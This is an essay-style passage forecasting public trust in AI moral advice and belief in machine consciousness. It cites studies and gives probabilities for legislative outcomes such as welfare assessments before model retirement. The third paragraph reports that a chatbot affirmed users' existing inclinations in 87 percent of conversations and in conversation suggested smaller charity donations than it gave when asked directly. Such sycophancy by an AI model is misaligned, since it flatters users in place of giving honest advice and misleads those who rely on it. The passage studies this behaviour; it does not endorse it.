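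Several studies suggest that people separate good advice from moral authority. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants thought a reasoning model was better than they were at logic, but people who interacted with an AI did not treat it as the final authority on right and wrong. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of military decisions, often doubted a robot adviser's moral understanding even when they agreed with it. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people were more willing to let machines check whether moral rules are followed than make moral decisions. They thought a machine would have no selfish reason to bend the rules, but that moral decisions required human qualities.

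People may be influenced by an AI's moral advice whatever they say about its authority. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice changed people's views on sacrificing one life to save five, even when it gave no argument. But AI advice does not always have a measurable effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 rated their adviser as much more trustworthy than did those who talked to another participant (d = 0.92). Average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

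The model seems to have gone along with its users. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. In 87 percent of conversations, it affirmed what people were already inclined to do, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers.

If machines become people's preferred moral advisers, trust in them will probably rise more than deference to them, at least while companies build machines that agree with their users. Legislators would be more likely to restrict unsupervised AI counselling, as Illinois has, than to let a machine pass sentence in court. The main prediction would be wrong if a poll found that most people wanted an AI to make such decisions with nobody able to overrule it.

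**Belief in machine consciousness.** The estimate of a 5 percent chance that belief reaches half by 2030 relies mainly on five years in which belief did not rise. It would be too low if companions with faces and long memories affect people more than chatbots have. Caviola and Saad's median of 60 percent does not conflict with this estimate, because their experts were assuming that a digital mind already existed and that ten years had passed. Those experts gave only a 20 percent chance of one existing by 2030. The researchers also warn that their sample probably included too many people who think digital minds likely or important.

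If the belief that machines feel did spread, the machines people find most appealing would probably benefit most. Science Focus points out that people's concern for animals has depended more on fluffy ears and big eyes than on capacity for pain, which suggests that a charming AI companion would win sympathy long before a program that schedules freight. People who believe a machine feels might confide in it more, but that belief gives them no reason to think its advice is correct. The belief also wouldn't necessarily change support for bans, which shifted inconsistently in the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues.

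Lawmakers would probably start with measures that cost companies little, such as a duty to assess a model's welfare before retiring it. There is perhaps a 50 percent chance that some American state or national legislature would pass such a measure within three years of the milestone, and a 5 percent chance that any would make an AI a legal person. The Sentience Institute already asks about sentience, subservience and legal rights in the same survey. If support for legal rights rose from 31 percent to more than half as belief in AI sentience spread, the comparison with animals would have misled us, because people have mostly refused to give animals such rights even though they hardly doubt that animals have feelings.
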